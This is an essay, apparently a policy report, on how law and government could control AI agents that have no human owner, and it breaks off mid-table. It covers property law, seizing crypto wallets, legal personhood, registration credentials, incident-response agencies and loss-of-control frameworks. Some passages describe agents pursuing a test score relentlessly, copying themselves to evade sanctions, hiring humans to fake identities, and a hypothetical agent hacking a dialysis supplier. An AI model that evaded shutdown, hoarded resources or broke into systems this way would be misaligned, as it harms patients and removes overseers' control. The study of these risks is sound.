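American states can take the property of people who die without heirs. They also have unclaimed property laws, which require a company such as a bank or cryptocurrency exchange to hand a customer's account to the state after several years of inactivity, often three to five. In most cases the state only looks after the money and must return it if the owner appears. These laws apply only when a company holds the asset, so they don't cover a wallet that only the agent controls. The account must also be inactive, and an agent that keeps trading may make it look active long after its owner has died.

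The common law distinguishes lost from mislaid property. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) explains that a finder can usually keep a banknote lying on a restaurant floor, but the restaurant looks after a wallet that a customer left behind. In 1995 an Iowa court treated money hidden in an aeroplane's wing as mislaid and refused to give it to the finder. A hosting company might make a similar claim to an agent's coins, but it would have trouble showing that it possessed coins it could not move.

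### *Van Loon* and the agent's code

All these routes require property to take. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), the Fifth Circuit held that the unchangeable code of the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash was not property, so American sanctions could not block it. The court took property to mean something "capable of being owned", and treated the right to exclude other people as a central part of ownership. In 2020, more than 1,100 people took part in a ceremony that permanently removed the developers' control over the main contracts. The court contrasted those contracts with a vending machine, which its owner can unplug.

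Nobody could shut down a sealed agent on a public blockchain either. The Fifth Circuit called a contract "mutable" if a party or group manages it and can change it. *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer* notes that such contracts may still be open to sanctions because people can own or control them. An agent that rewrites its own code changes without anyone managing it. Since the court was concerned with the lack of human control, its reasoning would probably cover that agent too.

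The reasoning does not extend to the agent's money. The court gave money as an ordinary example of something people can own, and it quoted a description of the coins in Tornado Cash as the North Korean hackers' "assets", even though nobody owned the code that held them. The test is also whether a thing can be owned, so coins in a sealed agent's wallet meet it even if their last owner has given them up.

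Sanctions on the money might still fail because they require a foreign interest in it, and nobody has an interest in money that truly has no owner. The court did not decide whether Tornado Cash was an "entity" that could have an interest in anything. Levin and colleagues pointed to a similar appeal in another circuit that might have come out differently, but that appeal ended without a ruling after the Treasury lifted the sanctions.

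### Fagan's proposal

Frank Fagan, a law professor, argues that the law should give every autonomous AI system an owner. Otherwise, people could disown profitable software, secretly collect what it earned and avoid tax and liability. Fagan would assign ownership by two old rules. Under accession, a new thing belongs to the owner of the thing it came from, as a calf belongs to the owner of the cow. Under first possession, an unowned thing, such as a wild animal, belongs to whoever takes control of it first.

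Fagan applies accession to AI systems that can be traced. Suppose a company tells its agent to make a profit, and the agent creates a second agent that sells software based on the company's inventions. Under accession, the company should own the second agent and its earnings, because it made the more important contribution and would invest less if it expected to lose the rewards. Fagan also applies accession to some untraceable systems. If one is found on a firm's private server that outsiders can't reach, the firm should own it.

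For an untraceable system in a commercial cloud, Fagan prefers a rule of first possession, which gives ownership to the first person to decrypt the agent and take control of it. Fagan's reason is that a cloud host such as Amazon did nothing to attract the agent and has no special reason to improve it. If capturing the agent costs more than it is worth, the government or a charity could offer a bounty. Fagan opposes making the state the default owner because officials without competitors would have little reason to act quickly.

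The rule for private servers creates useful incentives if the firm knows about the agent. A firm liable for what runs on its server will want to check it, and can switch it off. But if liability depends on what the firm finds, some firms will avoid looking. Fagan suggests that insurance could cover the cost, though an insurer would need a way to tell a careful firm from one that never checked.

A first-possession rule is riskier because it would reward people for breaking into agents that appeared to have no owner. From the outside, an abandoned agent looks much like one whose owner values privacy. Fagan acknowledges that hacking laws and cloud contracts would have to change to allow captures. A waiting period with public notice to possible owners would reduce the danger, but it would also slow captures, and speed is what makes the rule attractive.

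The rule also fits money better than software. Fagan considers decrypted access a clear test because a person either controls the code or doesn't. But an agent can have many copies, so two hunters could each capture one and meet the test while other copies kept running. A coin can't be in two wallets at once, so a hunter who obtained the key could empty the wallet and leave the agent running. To prevent this, the law would have to make the captor responsible for the agent as well as its money. That would discourage people from capturing the most dangerous agents, which may owe their victims more than they hold.

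The government could pay bounties for removing agents that nobody wants to own. *Python Hunting* (Stone and Stone) compares abandoned AI-controlled machines to the Burmese pythons that pet owners probably released into the Florida Everglades. There may be nobody to sue for the damage, and Florida pays hunters to kill the snakes. Unlike a python, however, software can be copied for almost nothing, so a bounty on each captured copy would reward people for making more. The government would have to withhold payment until every copy had stopped, which is much harder to verify.

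English courts might not accept the accession half of the proposal without legislation. Thaler argued that he owned DABUS's inventions as a farmer owns a cow's calf. The UK Supreme Court rejected this in 2023, and Lord Kitchin found "no principled basis" for applying accession to ideas for inventions, which are not tangible property (quoted in IPwars' *UKSC rejects Thaler and DABUS*, 2023). Thaler had also argued that he was the inventions' first rightful possessor, according to the Solicitors Journal's *Can patent protection be obtained for inventions generated by AI?*

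The judgment concerned patents. Coins are now more clearly property than an unpatented idea, but they are still intangible, so an owner claiming an agent's earnings would do better to argue that the agent was a tool for collecting payments.

Fagan's objection to state ownership is sound when only the agent has the key, because declaring the Crown or Ohio the owner would not move the coins. It is weaker when a company can move the money. An exchange that is willing to hand over a dead customer's account needs to know who is entitled to it, and a rule making the state the owner would settle that.

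### Companies that can move the money

A court can order a person to reveal a private key and punish them for refusing. Punishment has no effect on an agent, and the maker of a sealed agent may not know the key. Officials therefore have to find the key themselves or find a company that can move the money without it.

Investigators can sometimes find the key. In 2021 the FBI recovered 63.7 bitcoin of the ransom that Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, had paid to hackers. The FBI had the private key to the wallet but did not say how it got the key. If an agent runs on an ordinary server, its key may be in the server's memory or files, and investigators with a search warrant could copy it. A trusted execution environment is designed to prevent such copying.

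Stablecoins are digital tokens that normally keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. They are easier to freeze because the issuer, a company such as Circle or Tether, can generally block the tokens at a given address without the holder's key. Under the GENIUS Act of 2025, which takes effect by January 2027, issuers operating under American law must be able to freeze, seize or destroy their tokens when they receive a lawful order. The order still needs a legal basis, such as an offence. Tether has also frozen many addresses at the request of police, and an issuer that acts voluntarily may not wait for prosecutors to prove a crime.

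Bitcoin and ether have no issuer. Qu and colleagues point out that nobody can disable a wallet of this kind through the network's own rules. Officials would have to wait until the agent sent coins to an exchange, which could freeze the account, or to a host or model provider that would cooperate. The agent could first make the coins harder to trace by passing them through a mixer such as Tornado Cash, whose unchangeable contracts are still available.

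Seizure also depends on how the agent shares its money with its copies, and Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements. In one, each copy has its own wallet, so officials would have to seize each wallet separately. In another, all the copies use a wallet that the developer can also open, so officials could get the key from the developer. In the third, each copy has a private wallet but sends part of its surplus to the developer. These payments would help investigators find a person profiting from the agent, though that person might no longer be able to direct it.

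### Whether losing its money would stop an agent

An agent that pays by the hour for its server and its model would stop soon after it ran out of money. Freezing its funds would be particularly useful if officials could identify its wallet but not its server, or if the host was in a country that ignored their orders.

But an agent may need very little money to keep running. Qu and colleagues cite a report that one cheap model can run for about a dollar an hour. At that rate, officials who seized 99 per cent of a million-dollar wallet would leave $10,000, enough to run the agent for more than a year. The blog-writing agent that made about $200 in a week would have covered the $168 needed to run such a model, with a little left over for the server. To stop an agent, officials therefore have to freeze nearly all its money and keep freezing new income.

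A freeze could also make an agent more dangerous. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent trying to maximise its revenue may find that illegal work pays better. An agent that lost its savings but still aimed to keep running would have more reason to steal money or computing power. Officials would do better to seize the funds and disconnect the known servers at the same time, just as police often arrest suspects and freeze their accounts on the same morning.

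An agent that runs a downloaded model on hijacked computers has no bills, because the owners of those computers unknowingly pay for the electricity. Seizing its wallet might help compensate its victims, but the agent would keep running.

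## The view that the agent should have a legal status or be refused service

Regulators such as the FTC and the FCA have power only over people and organisations. Legislators could therefore make the agent, or an organisation attached to it, a legal person that officials can sue. Alternatively, they could leave the agent without legal personhood and bar hosts, banks and model providers from serving it unless a registered person takes legal responsibility for it.

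If an agent had legal status, the state could take the agent itself to court. The state could also have it refused service, which would cut it off without the need for a defendant. Several scholars want both, because an agent has little reason to accept legal duties if it can buy everything it needs without them.

### Fictional persons and legal identity

Alexander and colleagues stress that the two kinds of legal person are very different. Fictional persons, such as companies, have only the rights that the law gives them, and a court can dissolve them. A human being has a legal identity, which the state usually records by issuing a birth certificate. That identity includes the rights to life, due process and freedom from slavery, which the state can't withdraw for convenience.

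If legislators chose fictional personhood, the software would remain an object. The legal person would be an organisation attached to it and run by humans, much as Māori and government representatives act for the Whanganui River in New Zealand. Public bodies could deal with that organisation as they do with any company. The FTC could sue it if it operated for profit, and a court could fine it or freeze its bank account. In most American states the attorney general can ask a court to dissolve a corporation that abuses its powers, and in Britain a minister can petition to wind one up in the public interest.

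But somebody has to set up the organisation first, so an unregistered agent would not have one. A court could appoint a guardian afterwards, but the guardian would have legal authority over the agent without having its password.

Alexander and colleagues tentatively prefer legal identity for some advanced future systems. They are thinking mainly of robots that people may want to marry, leave money to or free from something like slavery. They accept that a fictional person might be enough if the only aim were to give victims somebody to sue. That aim is closer to what a public body needs when an agent has no principal.

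If the agent had legal identity, prosecutors could charge it and courts could fine it, but no official could dissolve it. A product recall would also become difficult, because a developer withdrawing a dangerous model would have to respect the model's rights. Alexander and colleagues reply that officials could pause a system without permanently harming it and then weigh its rights against public safety. They also suggest that an agent would be more likely to accept a recall if it expected fair treatment. The first reply is reasonable when officials control the machines, but the second is a guess about systems that do not exist yet.

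States would register such agents by issuing what Alexander and colleagues call an "existence certificate". But when a state grants legal identity, it recognises a person who already exists, and a child without a birth certificate still has rights. An unregistered agent that met the criteria would presumably have rights too, so officials who found one on a server might have to decide whether it was a person before deleting it.

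None of this would have affected the incidents of 2026. Alexander and colleagues would continue to treat today's language models as objects and let legislators and courts decide which later systems qualify for a legal status.

### A bundle of duties

Leibo and colleagues think the choice between two kinds of person is too rigid. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate and recombine to suit a purpose. An agent could be punished without having a vote, or make contracts without anyone deciding whether it is conscious.

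Leibo and colleagues considered and rejected a simpler rule that every agent must have a human or corporate owner or guardian. An owner, who has rights over the agent, or a guardian, who has a duty to look after its affairs, can die or disappear. Even an owner who is easy to find may avoid liability by arguing that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. Leibo and colleagues therefore want a default status that attaches to the agent itself.

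Their least sinister example is an agent that people trust to settle a certain kind of dispute. Its owner dies, and it goes on giving sensible rulings for years. Then conditions change, the rulings become harmful, and nobody is there to correct them.

Leibo and colleagues propose that a registrar give each agent a title, meaning a licence to take part in the economy. A court could seize the agent's operating funds or order the "arrest" of its core software, and the registrar could revoke the title. Companies that supply language models would check a list of sanctioned agents before serving a customer. Leibo and colleagues compare the result to medieval outlawry, in which a court withdrew the law's protection from an offender and left others to shun him.

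The default status is the only status proposal meant to cover an agent with no identifiable owner. A court could name the agent as a defendant whether or not it had registered. However, revoking a title would not affect an agent that never had one, and a court can already hear an action against property without calling it a person. The default status would place duties on the agent, but officials would still have to find its money or its servers.

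Alexander and colleagues also object to hybrids of this kind. They argue that a person created by law can act only through people appointed to act for it, and that declaring software a person doesn't provide those people. In court, the problem would be who appears for the agent. A shipowner usually turns up to get the ship back, but an ownerless agent may have no one to instruct a lawyer.

### The algorithmic corporation

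In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its human owners would have to disclose their identities, and a sale would take effect only once it appeared on a public register.

The proposal partly responds to the difficulty of counting agents. Arbel and colleagues imagine a householder who lets an assistant speed up the home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult other companies' models and a mapping service. Three months later the FBI arrives, because something in the chain has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can say whether the rest are one agent or dozens.

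An A-corp makes the count unnecessary. It has a secret digital key, and whatever uses that key acts for the company. The AI manager that holds the main key can issue narrower permissions, such as letting one copy spend up to $100 and another only read settings. A bank that receives a payment order checks the signature against the register in a fraction of a second. If something goes wrong, investigators trace the permissions back to the main key, then to the A-corp and its owner.

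Existing regulators could use most of their powers against such a company. The FTC could sue it as a corporation, and the FCA could treat it as a person that needs authorisation to trade. Arbel and colleagues expect courts to confiscate the assets of harmful A-corps and, if necessary, extinguish the A-corps themselves.

Police and prosecutors would gain less. A company's guilty intention normally has to come from a human who works for it, and an A-corp may have no human staff. The proposal makes every act under the key the company's act, but it doesn't specify whose knowledge counts as the company's. Unless legislators settled that, a prosecutor would have a defendant but might be unable to prove the crime.

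The design works well for one kind of orphaned agent, the kind whose owner has died. The owner's shares in the A-corp pass to heirs, as with any company. The heirs might not know the secret key, but they could wind up the company, and the registrar could stop recognising the key. The agent might keep running, but it could no longer sign a valid contract or pay from the company's bank account.

The A-corp does much less for an agent that never had a registered owner. Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, points out that it presupposes an identifiable human owner, which an "untethered" agent lacks. In early summer 2026, President Javier Milei of Argentina proposed going further and letting AI agents own, manage and answer for their own corporations. His proposal would cover an agent with no owner if the agent chose to incorporate, but the register would no longer lead to a human.

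Political opinion elsewhere tends to oppose giving AI a legal status. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested studying a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, mainly so that victims would have someone to claim from. The following year, 285 politicians, researchers and other experts signed an open letter against it. Utah passed a law in 2024 denying AI legal personhood, and Pearson reports that a handful of American states have recently considered similar bills. An A-corp might still be allowed under such a law, because the company would be the legal person and the AI only its manager, but that would depend on the wording of each statute.

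### Registration tied to a person

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping agents as legal objects. Under its Autonomy Under Law Architecture, each AI system is entered on a register and anchored to "one or more identified legal persons". A machine-readable legal document travels with the agent, and software checks each act against it as the act happens. The document can also bring in the legislation and court decisions that apply at that moment.

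They argue that existing protocols can show that an agent had permission to enter a system, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether that person had the authority to give the permission. They therefore want an independent registry where agents must be registered before they can take part in the economy, and they want organisations to admit only registered agents.

Anchoring an agent to more than one person gives some protection against orphaning. A small firm could register its founder as well as the company, so that one would still answer for the agent if the other disappeared. The architecture also allows the agent's authority to be revoked, which Blycha and colleagues call a "legal kill switch". An agent can still run without authority, so the switch works only if the companies the agent deals with check the register and refuse to serve it.

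Revocation also requires someone to notice that the responsible person has gone. A credential that expires avoids this problem. Suppose a registry issued 30-day credentials that the responsible person had to renew. If the owner of a trading agent died, nobody would have to report the death or even know that the agent existed. The credential would lapse within a month, and the exchange, the host and the model provider would stop serving the agent. Web browsers already warn users away from websites whose security certificates have expired.

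For this to work, the agent must not be able to renew its own credential, so renewal would need a step only the owner could complete, such as an identity check. Owners would also need a grace period, because people fall ill and forget, and an agent that manages a hospital's orders should not stop because its supervisor is on holiday.

Refusal by private companies would not in itself give officials new power. Pearson describes a suggestion by Shruti Rajagopalan, a researcher at George Mason University, that would come closer to doing so. It would treat an agent that cannot show a registration as "presumptively unlawful", like a ship without a nationality. The comparison is useful because the law of the sea allows a warship to board a vessel on the high seas on reasonable grounds to suspect that it has no nationality, even without evidence of smuggling or piracy.

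A statute could copy that arrangement by letting a named body order a host to disconnect any agent that lacked a valid credential. Officials would not have to prove a crime, find a culprit or wait for a catastrophe, requirements that prevent most existing powers from being used. But hobbyists would also be at risk, since a harmless program that a student forgot to register could be disconnected just like a destructive one. The statute could deal with most such cases by allowing a short period to register before disconnection, unless the agent was already causing harm.

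### Plans for the owner's death

Hu and Fangting's *Agent Inheritance Protocol* explores a fictional technical standard, dated February 2035, that requires every agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and a named heir. When a registry records the owner's death, the heir has a fixed period to claim the agent. If nobody does, verified humans vote on a new steward. If too few vote, the agent passes to a commons that the community governs.

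The designers then look for ways to exploit their own rule. Criminals bribe the people who certify deaths, and a living woman learns a day later that control of her agents has passed to someone else. Others hide a real death and keep the profits. Because control passes automatically when a particular person dies, the rule also gives somebody a motive for murder. The designers respond by adding more witnesses, delays and a chance for the supposedly dead owner to object. In the last round, an agent hires people to pass identity checks on its behalf and gains control of itself by inventing a human heir.

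This is fiction, so it is not evidence of how people or agents would behave, but the weakness it describes is real. Any system that relies on a verified human gives an agent a reason to fake or hire one, and this applies equally to credentials that an owner must renew.

Most of the danger comes from making the transfer automatic. Ordinary probate is slow, but a court can ask to see the heir. Apple and Google already offer something between the two for personal data. Apple lets a user name a contact who can request access to the account with a death certificate and an access key, and Google can share chosen data after a long period of inactivity. A host could likewise ask customers to name a successor, and could stop an agent if the successor declined it. On ordinary servers, this would give heirs control that a will alone cannot, but it would not help with a sealed agent.

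### Whether status would shield developers

On 30 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility. He also said that many ethical principles for AI are already known but the world lacks the institutions to apply them, according to Catholic World News in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026).

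If the Canadian airline that blamed its chatbot had been able to register the chatbot as an A-corp, the airline's excuse would have been true, and the passenger might have had to sue a company with very little money.

Alexander and colleagues reply that personhood does not end other people's liability. Employers are liable for what their employees do, and parents can sometimes be liable for what their children do. Arbel and colleagues add that an A-corp's owners would lose whatever they had invested in it. Courts could make the owners pay more if they had underfunded the company or used it for fraud, and owners would remain liable for their own negligence.

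These replies are sound when an owner has done something wrong, but weaker when nobody was at fault, because Arbel and colleagues want owners to have limited liability by default, partly to encourage people to register. A firm could then put $50,000 into an A-corp, collect the profits for years and lose only the $50,000 if the agent did $5 million of damage. Arbel and colleagues say they would accept stricter liability if experience showed it was needed.

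Compulsory insurance or a minimum deposit would be a better safeguard than relying on courts to hold the people behind the company liable. Leibo and colleagues find a precedent in the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave owner let a slave trade with. The owner's liability was capped at the value of the fund, so victims could recover no more than that. A modern version would have to base the amount on the damage an agent could do, which insurers may find hard to estimate.

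The Pope's objection is most persuasive against Milei's proposal and default personhood, since both would create defendants with no human behind them. It is less persuasive against the A-corp, whose register is meant to name a human owner. A register is also one of the institutions the Pope said were missing.

### Whether penalties would change what an agent does

The historian Yuval Noah Harari responded to Milei by asking what anyone could do to an entity with no money to lose and no body to imprison. Rajagopalan similarly argues that "only humans respond to the incentives the law creates".

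Arbel and colleagues answer that a penalty can deter an agent that doesn't fear it. An agent needs computing power and money to pursue its goal, so a capable one should avoid acts that would make it lose them. Pearson gives the example of an agent that wants only to read Proust all day. It has no use for a yacht, but it needs computing power to read, so a fine would reduce how much it could read.

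The argument is plausible but untested. OpenAI's agents showed in July how persistently software can pursue a test score, but a fine that a court imposes a year later is a much weaker signal. By then, the copies that did the damage may have stopped running, and whatever holds the company's key may run on a different model. Pearson calls this gap between what decides and what pays the "incidence problem".

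A fine also deters an agent only up to the value of what it owns. Economists call a defendant with too few assets to pay a judgment "judgment-proof". Lawmakers could require a large deposit before registration, but Pearson notes that an agent with no human backer would first have to earn the deposit while unregistered.

Some people in AI safety worry that owning property would make a hostile agent stronger. It might behave well for years while building up a fortune, then turn on people. Arbel and colleagues reply that such an agent would seek resources anyway, and that courts can monitor and confiscate a registered company's assets more easily than hidden ones. But courts lose that advantage once the agent moves the money out of their reach, so limits on large transfers would matter more than the power to confiscate.

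Leibo and colleagues point out that sanctions can deter an agent and can also take a faulty one out of operation, which works whatever the agent's motives are. This is a better reason than deterrence for a public body to want the power to dissolve an A-corp or revoke a title, provided that hosts and banks then refuse to deal with the agent.

A sanctioned agent could copy itself and register the copy under a new name. Company directors do something similar when they close an indebted firm and open another, which lawyers call a phoenix company. Leibo and colleagues would record which agent created which, and put the successors of a sanctioned agent on probation or refuse to register them. That would catch a copy whose origin was on record, but a copy that hired a stranger to register it would look new.

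### Agents that never register

Pearson concedes that registration would mainly catch agents that were "mostly law-abiding to begin with". Other agents could use hosts that ignore the rules, privately owned hardware or stolen credentials, or pay a person to open an account for them. Blycha and colleagues also list participants outside their framework as one of its limits.

Arbel and colleagues would therefore require agents to present credentials, and businesses to check them or share liability for the harm. They compare this to the rules that make banks identify their customers. A company that sold computing power to an unregistered agent would also have no valid contract to enforce. The agent would be "unbanked" and would pay more for everything, a serious problem if it barely covers its costs.

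A business that must refuse unregistered agents will have to check whether its human customers are human, because an agent can pretend to be a person. This makes it hard to believe Arbel and colleagues' claim that the requirement would impose no new identity checks on people who transact for themselves. Leibo and colleagues foresee a market in which poor people sell their proof of humanity to machines. Arbel and colleagues also describe a lighter version that would annoy fewer people but leave more gaps, because it covers only fields such as finance, health care and critical infrastructure, where businesses already check identities more carefully.

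Refusing service also works only on agents that ask for it. OpenAI's agents did not apply to Hugging Face for an account and would not have stopped if asked for proof of legal status. An agent running on hijacked computers also doesn't need a host to accept it as a customer. Blycha and colleagues cite research that Anthropic published in October 2026 suggesting that models may soon be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre. If so, rules for commercial hosts would not reach some of the most capable agents.

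Most orphaned agents, by contrast, are not evading anything. A dead man's trading program, for example, keeps using the accounts he opened with the companies he chose. If those companies had to check for a credential that he renewed every month, the program would lose access soon after he died, without an official having to find it.

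## Which body would lead, at home and across borders

If a dead man's trading program started breaking into a hospital's computers, the police, the intelligence services, a cyber agency and a health ministry could all have reason to act. Governments usually deal with such overlaps by naming a lead body in advance. The lead body divides the work and makes sure each body knows what the others are doing. It does not normally gain the other bodies' powers, so a good choice of lead saves time but cannot create legal authority that no statute grants.

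### The American division of roles

The White House's *Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), better known as Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41), assigns three roles. The FBI leads "threat response", which covers investigating the incident, identifying who is behind it and looking for ways to disrupt them. The Department of Homeland Security, through a centre that is now part of CISA, leads "asset response", which covers technical help for the victim and warnings to others at risk. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) leads intelligence support.

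The directive's definitions suit an agent without a principal. A cyber incident is an event that endangers computers, networks or the information on them, whether or not anyone caused it on purpose. The White House listed malfunction and human error as dangers alongside malicious activity. An incident is "significant" if it is likely to do demonstrable harm to, for example, national security, the economy or public health. The lead agencies normally form a joint group to handle a significant incident, as the FBI, CISA and ODNI did in December 2020 after Russian spies got into federal networks through SolarWinds software.

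PPD-41's division of roles fits an agent with no human principal less well. The directive gives threat response to the FBI because significant incidents often involve "at least the possibility of a nation-state actor". If nobody directs the agent, investigators may rule out that possibility within days, and the FBI may also lose the suspicion of a crime that it needs for its warrants. The directive has no rule for then passing the lead to another agency, and it doesn't change any agency's legal authority. The FBI could therefore remain in charge of disrupting the agent after losing the legal power to do so.

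PPD-41 still applies. In its September 2026 cyber strategy, the FBI cites it as the basis for its lead role. The strategy gives priority to arrests and prosecutions, but because many offenders live in countries that shelter them, the FBI also counts taking away their servers, money or tools as a success. That approach is sensible against an opponent nobody can arrest. DiMolfetta (2026), in *New FBI cyber strategy seeks faster action against hackers, larger industry role*, reports that the FBI wants to run disruption operations more often. However, its account of the threat covers only state-sponsored hackers and criminals working for profit.

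The intelligence role is less settled. PPD-41 gives it to ODNI through the Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center. In 2025, ODNI's *Fact Sheet* on its reorganisation called the centre redundant and moved its core functions to other parts of the office. Officials told Defense One (2025) that the centre was critical for sharing cyber threat information within the government and with other governments. ODNI's undated web page, *Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center*, still describes the centre as the lead federal agency for intelligence support. The formal role belongs to ODNI either way, but responders need to know which office to call in an emergency. CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024) might have helped with such details, but CISA issued it as a draft for public comment.

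On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced another body, a "Super Intelligence Force" headed by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC, according to Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026). Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) reports that the force told AI laboratories to report incidents. In November its members discussed how to get operators of critical infrastructure to describe AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). CISA normally deals with those operators, but it has been absent from public discussion of the force. Experts are concerned that the force could stumble without CISA, according to Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026).

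Neither of the task force's leaders could stop an agent that has no principal. The FTC needs a defendant. The director of national intelligence coordinates other agencies but cannot order a hosting company to disconnect a customer. Both could collect reports and advise the president, but another agency would have to act. The Future Society, a think tank, notes that California, New York and the EU now require companies to report AI incidents, but says that "reporting is not response" and that no federal plan covers an AI system that crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

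### Britain's lead government departments

Britain assigns each risk in its national risk assessment to a lead government department in advance, according to the UK Government's *Resilience Action Plan* (2025). That department plans for the risk and answers to Parliament for it. Local services handle most emergencies without help from ministers. In a "whole-of-system" crisis, such as a pandemic, the Cabinet Office coordinates the response alongside the lead department.

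The plan gives the example of a national power cut. The energy department would work on restoring the supply, while other departments would deal with the effects on their own sectors, such as health or education. The Cabinet Office would coordinate them, brief ministers and warn the public. The roles are fairly clear because electricity is plainly the energy department's responsibility.

No state body is the obvious one to lead the response to an AI agent. If an agent attacks a hospital, the health department has a claim to lead because patients are at risk, and so does the NCSC because the attack is a cyber incident. Under a scale that the NCSC and the police introduced in 2018, ministers lead in a national cyber emergency, the NCSC usually coordinates the response to serious incidents below that level, and police forces deal with local ones.

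A third candidate is the department responsible for AI. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a ministerial answer from February, Jarvis (2026) told Parliament that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology kept a register of AI risks that included loss of control. But he also said that AI appeared in the National Risk Register as a "chronic" risk, the term for long-term pressures such as climate change. The government usually responds to chronic risks with gradual policy changes, so that classification did not settle which body would lead in an emergency.

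A lead department also has only the powers that Parliament has given its ministers. The health secretary could spend weeks coordinating the response to an attack on hospitals without any authority over the server it came from. The UK Government has promised to publish a review of the Civil Contingencies Act by 2027, which could consider whether the Act's threshold suits an agent that spreads before it does much harm.

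### The statement of 12 October 2026

Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said in a written statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), that the government would "establish a specialist capability to respond to major incidents involving agentic AI". He wrote that when an agent causes serious harm, the government must be able to find out quickly what has gone wrong, contain the risks and support the people affected.

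The detailed part of the statement contains weaker commitments than the announcement. It says officials are taking "the first steps" and developing plans for how the government should respond. Narayan made the statement from the Cabinet Office, which is working with the NCSC, the AI Security Institute and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. He did not say which of these bodies would run the new capability or who would command it during an incident. The Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, chaired by Lord Vallance, oversees the wider programme.

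Narayan named no powers for the new team, and the only timetable was that work would continue "in the weeks and months ahead". He was also considering changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, including ways to identify and report near misses. The amendment on AI incidents that followed a week later would do more to help the team learn from an attack than to help it stop one.

The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warns that an incident involving agents could develop faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments are designed for. A team of experts with no powers of its own could save a good deal of time by recognising an agent, tracing its copies and telling each body which of its powers applied. The team would still have to ask the police, the intelligence services or a minister to use those powers.

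Woollacott (2026), in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, reports that the minister thought it "likely, if not inevitable" that Britain would suffer a major cyber attack like Australia's recent healthcare breach. He also promised to use "every power at our disposal", which leaves open what happens if the government's existing powers are unsuitable.

### RAND's study and Gruetzemacher's framework

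*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), divides the problem into detection, escalation and containment. They find that governments and developers share no definition of loss of control and do not agree on its warning signs. Developers' safety frameworks also set no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response.

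The missing threshold matters legally because most emergency powers depend on a minister or an official deciding that a situation is serious enough, and that decision is easier to make and defend if experts agreed on the signs beforehand. Somani and colleagues recommend agreed criteria, regular exercises for developers, and better tracking of computing resources, and they suggest that governments consider mandatory reporting.

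The recommendations make developers responsible for preparing containment measures, which does not help once a copy is running on somebody else's server. They also call for better coordination among government departments, AI safety institutes and developers, but do not name a body that should have the power to order a host to act.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) discusses in more detail what governments might do. Its conceptual framework combines earlier studies of AI emergencies with ideas from nuclear strategy and financial regulation, and sorts scenarios by features such as how capable a system is and how deeply it is embedded in infrastructure. Gruetzemacher does not test the framework in an exercise or against the incidents of 2026.

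Gruetzemacher separates accidental from adversarial loss of control. In an accident, such as a runaway interaction between trading systems, an automatic circuit breaker can halt everything and allow a quick restart, as stock exchanges do when prices collapse. An adversarial system works against the people trying to stop it, so they have to escalate in steps, with more senior officials authorising each one. The measures fall into three classes:

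- Class 0 affects a single data centre at most.
- Class 1 cuts off networks or computing power on a larger scale.
- Class 2 shuts down critical infrastructure such as electricity, at a near-certain catastrophic cost, and requires the highest political approval.

British law already allows something like this escalation. A host can disconnect one customer on its own authority, a minister can authorise MI5 to wipe identified servers, and emergency regulations can apply to every data centre in the country. In America a host can also disconnect a customer, but to go further, officials generally need a crime, a foreign connection or a threat of war. Congress would first have to create the "regulatory authority to mandate emergency shutdowns" that Gruetzemacher lists among the national measures.

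The framework also classifies incidents differently from the statutes. Gruetzemacher's test is whether the AI system is trying to undermine human control, while criminal liability depends on what some person intended. If an agent fought every attempt to remove it, Gruetzemacher's scheme would class it as an adversary, but a prosecutor could still treat the incident as an accident. Officials who adopted the framework might therefore call for the strongest measures just when the police were losing their powers.

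Gruetzemacher adds that officials must eliminate the agent before they restore the systems they have shut down, because a hidden copy could otherwise start up again. Eliminating it could take a long time, but British emergency regulations and American search warrants both expire within weeks, so officials would have to keep persuading ministers or judges that an agent they could no longer see was still a danger.

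### An agent that attacks a hospital supplier

Suppose a self-employed programmer in Cardiff sets up an agent to sell forecasts of demand for medical supplies, tells it to stay within the law, and then dies. The agent runs on a model that anyone can download. It rents servers in Slough, in Virginia and in a third country, and holds $200,000 in cryptocurrency. Eight months later it starts breaking into the computer systems of a company in Leeds that supplies dialysis equipment to British and American hospitals, because the company's order book would improve its forecasts.

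A cyberattack on a supplier can harm patients even if no hospital is attacked. In June 2024 criminals hacked Synnovis, a company that analyses blood tests for London hospitals. The hospitals had to postpone more than 10,000 appointments, and an NHS trust later found that a delayed blood test had contributed to a patient's death. Even so, ministers did not use their emergency powers under the Civil Contingencies Act.

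On the first day, the company in Leeds can disconnect its affected machines without anyone's permission. It calls the NCSC and the police, and its American office calls the FBI. All of them assume, with good reason, that they are dealing with criminals. The FBI gets a warrant for the server in Virginia, and the police in England can get one for the server in Slough.

A week later, the FBI's analysts have read the agent's files. They have the programmer's name, the addresses of all three servers and his instruction to obey the law. They also learn that he is dead. The incident now looks like an accident. The table shows each body's position from that point.

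| Body | Trigger | Power | Addressee | Missing element |
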